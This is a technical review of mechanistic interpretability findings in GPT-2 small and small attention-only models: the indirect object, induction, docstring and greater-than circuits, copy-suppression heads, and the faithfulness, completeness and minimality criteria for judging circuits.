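Each variable is 1 when its signal is original and −1 when it is reversed, and the token variable is 0 for an unrelated name. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. When both are reversed, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. All six measured values are 0.14 to 0.45 above the formula's predictions, which suggests that something outside these four heads also gives Mary a small advantage.

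It is less clear what the position signal encodes. When Wang and colleagues substituted S-inhibition outputs from sentences with extra text at the front, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), so the signal cannot be an absolute position. They expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the subject, but later work suggests it is the order of the two names. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to take an activation and generate inputs that would produce nearly the same activation, so that what the inputs have in common shows what the activation encodes. For head 7.3, the inputs shared the order of the names, while the names themselves and their absolute positions varied. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes single directions in the S-inhibition heads' output that are enough to switch a name mover's attention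 from one name to the other. Scaling down one such direction in head 8.10 strengthens the inhibition when the subject comes first and weakens it when the indirect object does. The original experiment could not distinguish order from distance because the two names are only one word apart in most of Wang and colleagues' templates, so swapping them changes both their order and the distance to the second mention.

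### The heads that find the repeated name

Wang and colleagues then made the S-inhibition heads the receivers. Patching into their values had the largest effect, while patching into their queries had no significant effect. Four heads active at the second "John" had a significant effect through those values, and they formed two pairs with different attention patterns.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads and proposed that they copy the position of the earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, here "and". Elhage and colleagues had already described this behavior in induction heads, which attend from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.

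An induction head can find the word "and" only if that word carries a record that "John" came before it. Wang and colleagues therefore patched into the induction heads' keys at that word to look for heads that write this record. They identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the preceding token, and called them previous token heads. Patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

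"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its duplicate token, induction and previous token labels by sampling 100 random tokens, repeating the sequence once, and measuring where every head in the model attended. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence, and both also raised the logit of the token that came next in the sequence. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other head did. This is stronger evidence for the labels than attention on the task sentences, because the random sequences were not used to select the heads.

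To find the source of the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the names stood in different positions. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly did. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" themselves, so they could pick up the name there.

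So far this makes 15 heads, and the eight backup heads described below bring the total to 23. The remaining three appear only in the appendices. Wang and colleagues found them by patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys, where 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 each had a positive effect. The evidence for their labels is thinner:

- 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also to words in between. Wang and colleagues called it a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. It does not stand out on random tokens, although on ordinary web text it attends to earlier occurrences of a repeated name.
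- 5.8 attends to the word after the first "John" more than to anything else except the start token, but with a weight under 0.1.
- 5.9 attends to that word and also to words before the first "John". It and 5.8 became "fuzzy" induction heads.

The only role proposed for the three is a guess that they amplify the position signal.

### Backup heads

Each class contained several heads that behaved much alike, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed some heads. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

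Wang and colleagues then repeated the first path patching experiment, from each head to the output, with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads, which already had a label. Of the others, they kept as backup heads the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. This 2% threshold is the only explicit numerical cut-off in the selection. They add that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

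The eight backup name mover heads behave quite differently from one another before the name mover heads are knocked out. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to the subject and the indirect object and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the subject. Head 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention and writes against it. All eight are grouped by their effect after the knockout, which is a different kind of evidence from that used for the other six classes.

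With this much redundancy, a search that removes one head at a time can miss heads that matter.

### All 26 heads, and what connects them

| Class | Heads | Active at | Found through | Main check on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | direct effect on the output | copy score above 95% |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | direct effect on the output, opposite sign | negative copy score of 98% |
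| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | name movers' queries | change in name movers' attention, transplanted signals |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0; fuzzy: 0.10 | second mention of subject | S-inhibition values; keys for 0.10 | random tokens, which 0.10 fails |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; fuzzy: 5.8, 5.9 | second mention of subject | S-inhibition values; keys for 5.8 and 5.9 | random tokens for 5.5 and 6.9 |
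| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first mention | induction heads' keys | random tokens |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | output, with name movers knocked out | attention patterns, which vary |

The search was entirely about connections, since each head after the first five (apart from the backups) entered the circuit because of what it sends to a particular input of particular heads. The published circuit nevertheless specifies few individual edges. Its diagram draws arrows between classes of heads, for example from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The four S-inhibition heads and three name movers have 12 possible query connections, and patching into the name movers' queries as a group does not show that all 12 matter. When Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit, they knocked out heads at token positions and left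 every connection among the remaining ones intact. They therefore tested a head-level description, in which the arrows explain the heads' roles. Researchers who later needed a list of edges had to derive one, which contained 1,041 edges.

The circuit includes only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues tested how much the omitted MLP layers matter. Knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any single later one had little effect. Knocking out all the later layers together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, which means the wrong name received a higher logit than the correct one. The MLP layers are therefore necessary to the behaviour as a group, but the circuit doesn't describe what they do.

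### Replacing judgement with a rule

Another team following the same steps might choose a different cutoff for including heads. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automated the backward search to see which heads a fixed rule would select. A head enters their circuit if the size of its effect exceeds the average by more than K standard deviations, with a stricter standard for early layers. At least one head's effect on the receiver must also exceed a minimum value. Each selected head then becomes a receiver, as in the manual search.

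They tried four values of K and four minimum values. Depending on the combination, the circuit for this task had from 13 to 115 heads. The smallest recovered 27% of the model's logit difference and the largest 114%. The version they chose for comparison had 21 heads and included 14 of the 15 heads in a manual circuit. That is good agreement on the core of the circuit, but the rule still requires judgement in setting the two thresholds, rather than in choosing individual heads.

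### The negative name movers as copy suppressors

Of all the labels from 2022, later work has revised that of the negative name movers most thoroughly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on ordinary web text, where most predictions have nothing to do with people's names. They found a general behaviour in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
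2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for words such as "war".

They first ablated the head and sampled from the 5% of predictions that this damaged most, which together account for half of the head's benefit to the model. Eighty percent of the sampled cases met a strict definition of the three steps.

The head's weights show the same behaviour. McDougall and colleagues tested the second step by giving the head a query that represents a predicted token and comparing it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the key of the same token. They tested the third step by calculating what 10.7 writes when it attends only to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

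They then deleted everything in the head's direct effect on the output except this mechanism. They kept its output only from earlier tokens that the model was strongly predicting, and within that output only the part that lowers the token's own logit. Their score compares the remaining damage with that from ablating the head completely:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

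Divergence here is the average distance between the altered and the original output probabilities. The score was 76.9% by this measure, but 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's prediction error. The baseline is also well above zero. Many other heads in the last three layers score over 50% when only the attention half or the output half of the procedure is applied, although none beats head 10.7 on the full procedure. The explanation of what determines the head's attention is weaker still. When McDougall and colleagues computed its attention from the predicted-token direction alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect, and 61% after adding related words and a fitted correction for each token.

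On the indirect object task, earlier components predict "Mary" because the name movers have just written it, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that the negative heads depend on the name movers by replacing what the name movers send them with values from sentences with three unrelated names. Both negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names. The original label correctly describes what the heads do on these sentences, but they have no special connection with names. The new account also adds a connection from the name movers to the negative heads, which explains why the negative heads attend to the right answer.

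This connection helps explain why the drop is only 5%. When an experimenter removes the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less from the right answer. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads. Most of the rest comes from backup heads, which work in the opposite way. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are removed, they attend to it more and copy it. How a backup head detects that a name has been copied is only partly clear, because removing the predicted-name direction from its input changes little. Wang and colleagues had guessed that compensation arises from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout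 cannot be the whole explanation.

Hedging may still be the reason such heads exist. Removing the direct effect of 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues list hedging as one of three theories of why the heads form, without choosing among them. The other two are that the heads suppress crude copying by earlier layers, and that they are a side effect of GPT-2 using one matrix for both reading and predicting tokens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do interpretability research, still groups the heads by their original 2022 classes and gives hedging as the hypothesis for the negative name movers. An agent that identified 10.7 as a copy suppressor would disagree with that reference and be closer to the evidence.

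### Other labels, and the three-step rule

Most of the other labels have held up. Huang and colleagues applied their decoding method to all 26 heads and reached a different interpretation for only three: 0.1, 0.10 and 5.9. In each case the original evidence was indirect. Wang and colleagues had shown where 0.1 and 0.10 attend but had only supposed that they copy a position, and they acknowledged that they had not had time to check what the duplicate token heads' matrices copy. Huang and colleagues found that 0.1 transmits the subject's name. This does not contradict the earlier transplants, in which changing the names had little effect, because decoding can recover information that later heads barely use. Huang and colleagues also point out that 5.9 hardly behaves like an induction head even on random text.

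The rule of discarding the repeated name has held up less well than the labels. A model that followed it strictly would do no better than chance when both names appear twice, as they do if a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the visit to the store and John's gift. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so repetition clearly matters.

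Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on sentences that repeat both names. It outperformed the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With a third "Mary", the gap widened to 3.17 against 1.23. They attribute the circuit's advantage to the knockout procedure. The original circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", so the procedure replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average. The circuit therefore receives only the signal that "John" is repeated, which favors the right answer. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends mostly to "John".

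On the altered sentences, most heads in the circuit attended much as they do on the originals. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the same heads. The connections changed a little because the extra mentions of Mary added edges, and the edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for sentences with two Marys and 85% for sentences with three.

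The task itself does not require so many heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports training tiny models only on a symbolic version of it. A one-layer model with one head could not solve it, but a one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly, with one head gathering evidence for the names and the other suppressing the wrong one. GPT-2 small learned from general text, and its heads also serve other purposes. According to *Talking Heads*, the S-inhibition heads are active on web text mainly in lists and other places where a writer should avoid repetition. At a comma in a list, for example, they attend to the items already listed.

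## Induction, docstring and greater-than: circuits described by their connections

Wang and colleagues followed connections to find the heads of the indirect object circuit, but they tested the finished circuit with every connection among those heads intact. Explanations of three other manually identified circuits rely more on connections. The induction circuit repeats text that appeared earlier, the docstring circuit fills in the documentation of Python functions, and the greater-than circuit picks a year later than a given year.

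### Induction as a claim about one connection

Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it is much more confident that "athan" comes next. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use this example and write the general pattern as [A][B]...[A], after which the model predicts [B]. The simplest mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, needs two heads:

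1. At [B], a previous token head in an early layer attends one token back. It writes a record into the stream at [B] that [A] came just before.
2. At the second [A], an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the token [A]. The record enters this head's key at [B], so query and key match, and the head attends to [B].
3. The induction head's value carries the identity of [B], and its output raises the logit of [B].

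The mechanism depends on the connection in step 2, from the output of the first head to the key input of the second, which a list of the two heads would omit. If the previous token head fed the induction head's value input instead, the induction head would copy information about the token before the one it attends to, which is a different computation. The need for this connection also explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, since a head cannot read the output of another head in its own layer.

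Elhage and colleagues note that induction heads can also use a second algorithm, based on arithmetic with positions, in models whose residual stream carries position embeddings, such as GPT-2. Behaving like an induction head therefore doesn't establish how a head is connected.

### Evidence from the weights

One head can use another's output only if the directions that the first writes overlap with those that the second reads. Elhage and colleagues measured this overlap from the weights with a composition score. For the key connection it is

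score = ‖W_QK(later) · W_OV(earlier)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(later)‖ × ‖W_OV(earlier)‖ )

W_OV is the product of a head's output and value matrices, and W_QK combines its query and key matrices. The bars denote the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a query connection, W_QK is transposed, and for a value connection, the later head's W_OV replaces W_QK. By a result that Wang proves, two heads in GPT-2 small with randomly oriented matrices would have an average squared score of 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

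Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a two-layer attention-only model and found strong key connections from one head in the first layer to several heads in the second. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads are induction heads. Their original chart showed almost no other composition, partly because a software bug made the code calculate a narrower quantity that responds strongly to induction and filters out other kinds of composition. The corrected chart keeps these key connections and adds others, including connections to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

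A high composition score shows that a head can read an earlier head's output, but not what it does with the information. For induction, the key connection has to match a token with itself, and the output has to copy the attended token. Elhage and colleagues checked both by multiplying the matrices along each route into one table, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and calculating its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. A random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whereas the induction heads' tables had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues on both routes. These heads were first noticed for their large key-composition scores, but those scores did not guarantee this result, because a strong connection can have eigenvalues of either sign. Positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because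 a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

They also tested the value connections that their account omits. They froze all attention patterns and reran the model so that no head's output could reach another head's value. The loss changed little, which supports omitting those connections for this particular model.

Later researchers have looked for the key connection in larger models. In the 2026 map of GPT-2 small's weights, Wang found that head 4.11, one of the two previous token heads in the indirect object circuit, has the highest key score into each of the model's five induction heads. The ranking matters more than the size of the score, because 55% of all possible key connections between heads score well above chance.

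In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) looked for the connection in the model's activity. Their method runs the model once, without patching, and divides credit for a component's output among the earlier components that contributed to its input. On 100 indirect object prompts, previous token heads appeared among the contributors to the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, while duplicate token heads appeared in 10%. The other connections that Wang and colleagues had reported also appeared on the expected inputs. S-inhibition heads contributed to the name movers' queries in every case, but to their keys in only 48%. Chen and colleagues caution that a contribution is not the same as a causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task.

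*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests whether induction depends on previous token heads by removing them from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, two open models with about a billion parameters. Ablating eight of these heads in Pythia lowered accuracy on synthetic induction prompts from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set gave 4.40%. In OLMo, ablating nine lowered accuracy from 1.00% to zero. These results are weak evidence because the starting accuracies are so low. The experiment also shows only that induction needs these heads, not that their information arrives through the keys.

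### Testing the wiring of three heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the induction account one connection at a time in a small model. The model has two attention-only layers of eight heads each and was trained on web text. Its position embeddings enter only the queries and keys, not the residual stream, which rules out the second algorithm. They used attention patterns on a few sentences to identify head 0.0 as a previous token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

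They measure the proportion explained, using the model's loss on each token as the output. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. First they patched every path through 1.5 and 1.6 with values from a random other text. The average absolute change in loss was 0.702 per token, and they use this figure as the total effect when scoring each claim about the wiring. A claim scores 0% if it is no more accurate than saying that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% only if it reproduces the model's loss on every token. Because the total effect covers only the two induction heads' contribution, the rest of the model cannot inflate the score.

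The simple story makes one claim about each input of the induction heads:

- The value depends only on the embedding of [B], with nothing from the first layer.
- The query depends only on the embedding of the second [A], again with nothing from the first layer.
- The key depends only on the output of head 0.0.

Testing a claim meant giving all the excluded paths the other text and leaving the remaining inputs unchanged. The table lists the scores for the simple explanation and three successive refinements of it.

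| Account of the wiring | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| First-layer heads also relay the relevant token | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Query and key use the last three tokens | 86.2% | 59.5% for both | | 55.2% |
| Head 1.5's key also sees [B] itself | not given | not given | not given | 73.5% |

The first refinement deals with first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position and so output a transformed copy of the token there. Induction heads can learn to read this copy as well as the original embedding, so removing it changes their input even though the copy carries no information from other positions. Allowing these routes sharply raised the value and query scores but hardly changed the key score, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at what else might reach the key.

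Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so an induction head that uses its output could match a longer sequence, such as [A1][A2][B]...[A1][A2]. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. The second refinement therefore agrees with the corrected chart of Elhage and colleagues, in which some induction heads also use the output of a head that attends further back. That chart describes a different model, and its evidence came from the weights.

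For the third refinement, they looked at individual tokens where the patched model did badly. Many had appeared earlier in the text without being part of a repeated phrase. They proposed that head 1.5 also does something cruder, which they call parroting, where it raises the probability of any earlier token that tends to recur, whatever came before it. On some other tokens, the patched model did better than the original. One text about two festivals contained "Newport Folk" and later "Newport", and the original model predicted "Folk" by induction. The next word was "Jazz", so the patched model, which was worse at induction, had a lower loss there.

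Splitting the data supports this. On tokens where induction should help, the three-token account left 0.219 of a total effect of 0.907 unexplained, so it explained 76%. On uncommon tokens that had occurred before, it left 0.777 of 1.444 unexplained, so it explained 46%. These percentages are comparable only with each other, because the breakdown uses a smaller baseline for the full dataset (0.432 instead of 0.702) and gives 44% there instead of 55.2%. Parroting requires head 1.5 to see [B] directly in its key, and allowing that produced the final 73.5%.

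The original labels were correct, since head 0.0 does mostly attend to the previous token and heads 1.5 and 1.6 do perform induction. The simple account of their inputs failed, scoring 28.2%, because the induction heads also read from other first-layer heads, partly for copies of information they already had. A description with only the three heads and one connection would therefore be right about each head's main job but wrong about most of what determines its output. The final account still leaves over a quarter of the effect unexplained, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the heads may do other things as well.

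The size of the measured shortfall depends on the measure. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports an earlier test of the same three heads. The researchers used only tokens after which induction tends to help and measured how much of the average loss increase each account recovered. Replacing the induction heads' output with that from other texts had raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The simple story recovered 35% of the difference. It scored higher than in the later test on the value (90%) and the key (79%), and about the same on the query (51%). Averaging the losses first lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which the later measure does not allow.

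The researchers' refinements show a trade-off between a high score and a specific claim. Adding the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous token raised the score to 62%, and extending this to the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Letting head 0.0 and three other heads run unaltered gave 91%, but this was close to claiming only that those heads matter in some unspecified way. They then claimed that the three other heads behave as if they attended only to the current token. The score fell to 86%, but they considered this the better result because the claim rules out more.

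### The docstring circuit

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak searched for a circuit in a four-layer attention-only model in 2023. The model had learned from ordinary text and Python code, and they looked for behaviours that it performed much better than a three-layer model did. The clearest was completing docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. A prompt has this form:

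```
def f(load, size, files, last):
    """...
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next token should be "files". The model is right about 75% of the time, and it can't have memorised the answer because all the names and descriptions are random words.

The model could be counting lines or matching names, by finding "size" in the definition and taking the name after it. Heimersheim and Janiak concluded that it does both to some degree. To isolate name matching, they added extra arguments to the definition so that counting would give the wrong answer. On these prompts the model was 56% accurate, against 17% for chance, and the average logit difference between the right name and the strongest wrong one was only 0.5.

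They chose the components by resample ablation on batches of 50 prompts, with three kinds of corrupted prompt. The first replaced "files" in the definition, the second replaced the names before it in the definition, and the third replaced the names in the docstring. For each one they patched the residual stream at every layer and position, which showed where the altered information sat at each stage. Then they patched each head at each position to find which one had moved it. This gave the following steps:

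1. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 copies in the information that the last name was "size".
2. At "files", head 2.0 attends to that comma and copies the information again, so the position of "files" now has a record of the name before it.
3. At the final ":param", head 1.4 attends to "size" in the docstring, because that name followed the previous ":param", and copies "size" to the last position.
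4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use "size" at the last position as a query, find the record at "files", and copy "files" to the output. Heimersheim and Janiak call them argument mover heads.

The last step is induction, but its query and key take more steps to form. In basic induction, the query comes from the current token and one head supplies the information in the key. Here an earlier head has to fetch the query, and the information reaches the key in two steps.

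None of the three corruptions changed the ":param" tokens, so patching couldn't reveal the head that marks which names follow them. Heimersheim and Janiak identified it as head 0.2 using an extra experiment and its attention patterns, but they were less confident about this result. Step 3 was also not fully explained, because "load" and "size" both follow a ":param", yet head 1.4 prefers the later one. Swapping the two names' position embeddings barely changed this preference. But head 0.4 attends mostly to the start of the text, and its attention there falls with distance. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns between the two names reversed head 1.4's preference, which is direct evidence that head 0.4 passes position information to head 1.4.

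Two more heads have smaller effects. Head 0.5 looked important at several positions, but its main role is to re-encode the current token, since fixing its attention so that every token attended only to itself lowered the logit difference by less than 0.1. Head 1.2 makes the argument movers attend less to names in the docstring, where they might otherwise pick "size" again.

To score the circuit, they kept these eight heads and replaced the output of all the others with values from other prompts:

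| Heads left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All heads | 56% |
| The eight heads in the circuit | 42% |
| The same eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| The same eight and 0.1, 1.0, 2.3 | 58% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The last row shows that two heads work against the right answer, so a circuit can reach the full model's score without including everything that affects that score. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for circuit-testing software, points out that the test replaced whole heads and not the specific edges in the published diagram. The four steps above are mostly claims about edges, so the 42% neither supports nor contradicts them. Later researchers tested the edges separately.

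### A head with several jobs

Head 1.4 appears twice in the docstring circuit. At the comma it attends to the previous token, much like a previous token head, and at ":param" it acts as an induction head. Heimersheim and Janiak used short prompts of the form X, three random words, X to test how it switches between these behaviors. When X was "param", or the line break and indentation that serve the same purpose in another docstring style, the head attended from the second X to the word after the first, as an induction head should. When X was a comma, it attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words it attended only to the start token, which usually means that a head is inactive. The head's behavior also depends on earlier tokens, since it performed induction from a comma when an equals sign came earlier, as in a list of arguments with default values.

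In follow-up work on the same head, researchers collected about 5 million rows of its attention patterns from 5,000 training texts. They assigned a row to a known behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. Attending to recent tokens was the most common, followed by inactivity and by patterns that fitted none of their categories. In one unclassified pattern that was clear by eye, the head often attends from the start of an indented line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

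They then built prompts for three of these behaviours and forced the head to attend only to the start token at the one position where the behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Average probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

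Doing the same at other positions had little effect. The model therefore relies on this head for at least three different things, and a label based on any one task describes only part of what the head does.

Listing head 1.4 only once in a circuit causes a practical problem, because the head does different jobs at the comma and at the last token. Ablating it at every position removes "size" from both sides of the match that the argument movers make, so the damage does not show which job mattered. A list of edges helps only partly. Induction at the final ":param" needs the connection from head 0.2 to the key of head 1.4, but if the graph has one node per head, the same edge also stays open at the comma, where the account gives it no role. Treating head 1.4 at the comma and at the last token as separate nodes solves this.

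Head 1.5 in the two-layer model performs induction and parroting at the same token, so separating positions would not distinguish the two behaviors. Their influences add up before the softmax turns them into one set of attention weights. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could tell them apart only by allowing or excluding particular paths into the key.

### The greater-than circuit

In GPT-2 small's circuit for number tasks, MLP layers do most of the computation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied the attention heads, using the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-". They patched one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much the output changed, and added them to a list in that order. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 alone recovered 72.8% of the loss, and eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. All the MLP layers and every connection into and out of the listed heads stayed active throughout. The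 result shows which heads carry the number but not where the comparison takes place.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a similar behaviour back through the MLP layers. Their prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 different nouns, centuries from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98. They left out years such as 1700 that GPT-2 reads as one token, since the model would never naturally produce "00" after "17". With p_y for the probability of the two-digit year y and YY for the start year, they measured

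probability difference = Σ p_y over y > YY − Σ p_y over y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p_(YY+1) − p_(YY−1)

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7%, and its most likely year was always valid. Its cutoff sharpness, which is used to check whether the model uses the start year, was 6.0%. This check is needed because a model that always answered "99" would give a valid year without comparing anything.

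The corrupted prompts replace the start year with "01". Almost every year is later than 01, so a component with this input raises years that are too early for the real sentence. Hanna and colleagues then worked backwards with path patching, taking both heads and MLP layers as possible senders, and read the important ones off heatmaps of the effects:

1. The output depends most on MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1.
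2. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLP layers before it.
3. MLP 10 depends mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. It has two routes to the output, one direct and one through MLP 11, and they patched both together.
4. MLP 9 depends mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
5. MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

This gives seven heads and four MLP layers. Both heads that did best on the "[N]-" prompts are among them, although the two groups used different sentences. Hanna and colleagues also included each head's weaker direct connection to the output.

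The seven heads attend from the last token to the start year. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix to get a score for each token. The heads most raise the score of the start year itself, which is not a valid answer, so they seem only to pass on which year it was. The output of MLP 8 looks similar and shows no sign of a comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after it.

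Patching a layer's direct route to the output separately from its routes through later MLP layers clarifies what MLP 8 does:

| Layer | Performance lost, direct route patched | Performance lost, routes through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 affects the output only directly. Ablating whole layers would show that MLPs 8 through 11 all matter, but not that MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs while MLP 10 acts mostly on the output directly.

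Hanna and colleagues also examined the neurons in MLP 10. A neuron can only scale a fixed vector up or down, so no single neuron can move the cutoff as the start year changes. Patching most of them individually had almost no effect. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one. It is less clear what information the neurons use. The start years lie in numerical order along directions in the input to these layers, but ablating those directions changed the model's performance little, so the computation may not use this order.

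To score the circuit, they gave the real prompt only to the paths in the diagram and the "01" prompt to everything else, including the other inputs to the four MLP layers. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the model's own, and the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. When they reversed the inputs, giving the circuit the "01" prompt and the rest of the model the real one, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so invalid years became more likely than valid ones.

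This test is stricter than the one for the docstring circuit because it also cuts the unlisted connections into the MLP layers. However, it goes back only as far as the seven heads, which received all their inputs from the real prompt. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extended the circuit back to the tokens. The heads' values at the start year come mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The extended circuit scored 71.5%, but it kept normal inputs to the heads' queries, because Hanna and colleagues treated the queries as a separate question. They also connected all the MLP layers within a group to one another, so the score supports the group's wiring as a whole but not each connection within it.

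*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used a different method and found much the same components, with one extra connection, from head 9.1 to MLP 10. The method replaces an MLP layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute that splits the layer's computation into many separately active features. On the greater-than prompts, the MLP 10 features that varied most received strong input, through head 9.1, from MLP 0 features associated with two-digit numbers. The original paper had singled out head 9.1 as an input to MLP 9 and to the output, and had described MLP 10 as depending mostly on earlier MLP layers.

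The circuit also handles some sentences that Hanna and colleagues didn't use to find it. With everything outside the circuit ablated, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices. It recovered only 67.8% on the rising sequence "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17". The model also uses MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 on this sequence, and adding them to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%.

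The same circuit produces wrong answers when the sentence calls for an earlier year. Given "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicts years after YY, and path patching shows that it uses the same components. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where greater-than would be right, the model repeats YY and uses a different set of heads and MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. The components do compute greater-than on the sentences that activate them, but their activation depends more on whether a sentence looks like a date range than on what it means.

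## Tests of a set of heads: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The scores for the docstring and greater-than circuits measure faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A circuit can score well on this measure and still omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria for the indirect object circuit, completeness and minimality. Later researchers have adopted, tightened or replaced all three.

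### The three criteria

Let M be the full model and C the set of heads in the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference over the test sentences when every head outside C outputs its average over the control sentences. F(M) is the same average for the full model. For a set of heads K, C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K, and M \ K is the full model with only those heads ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
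- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

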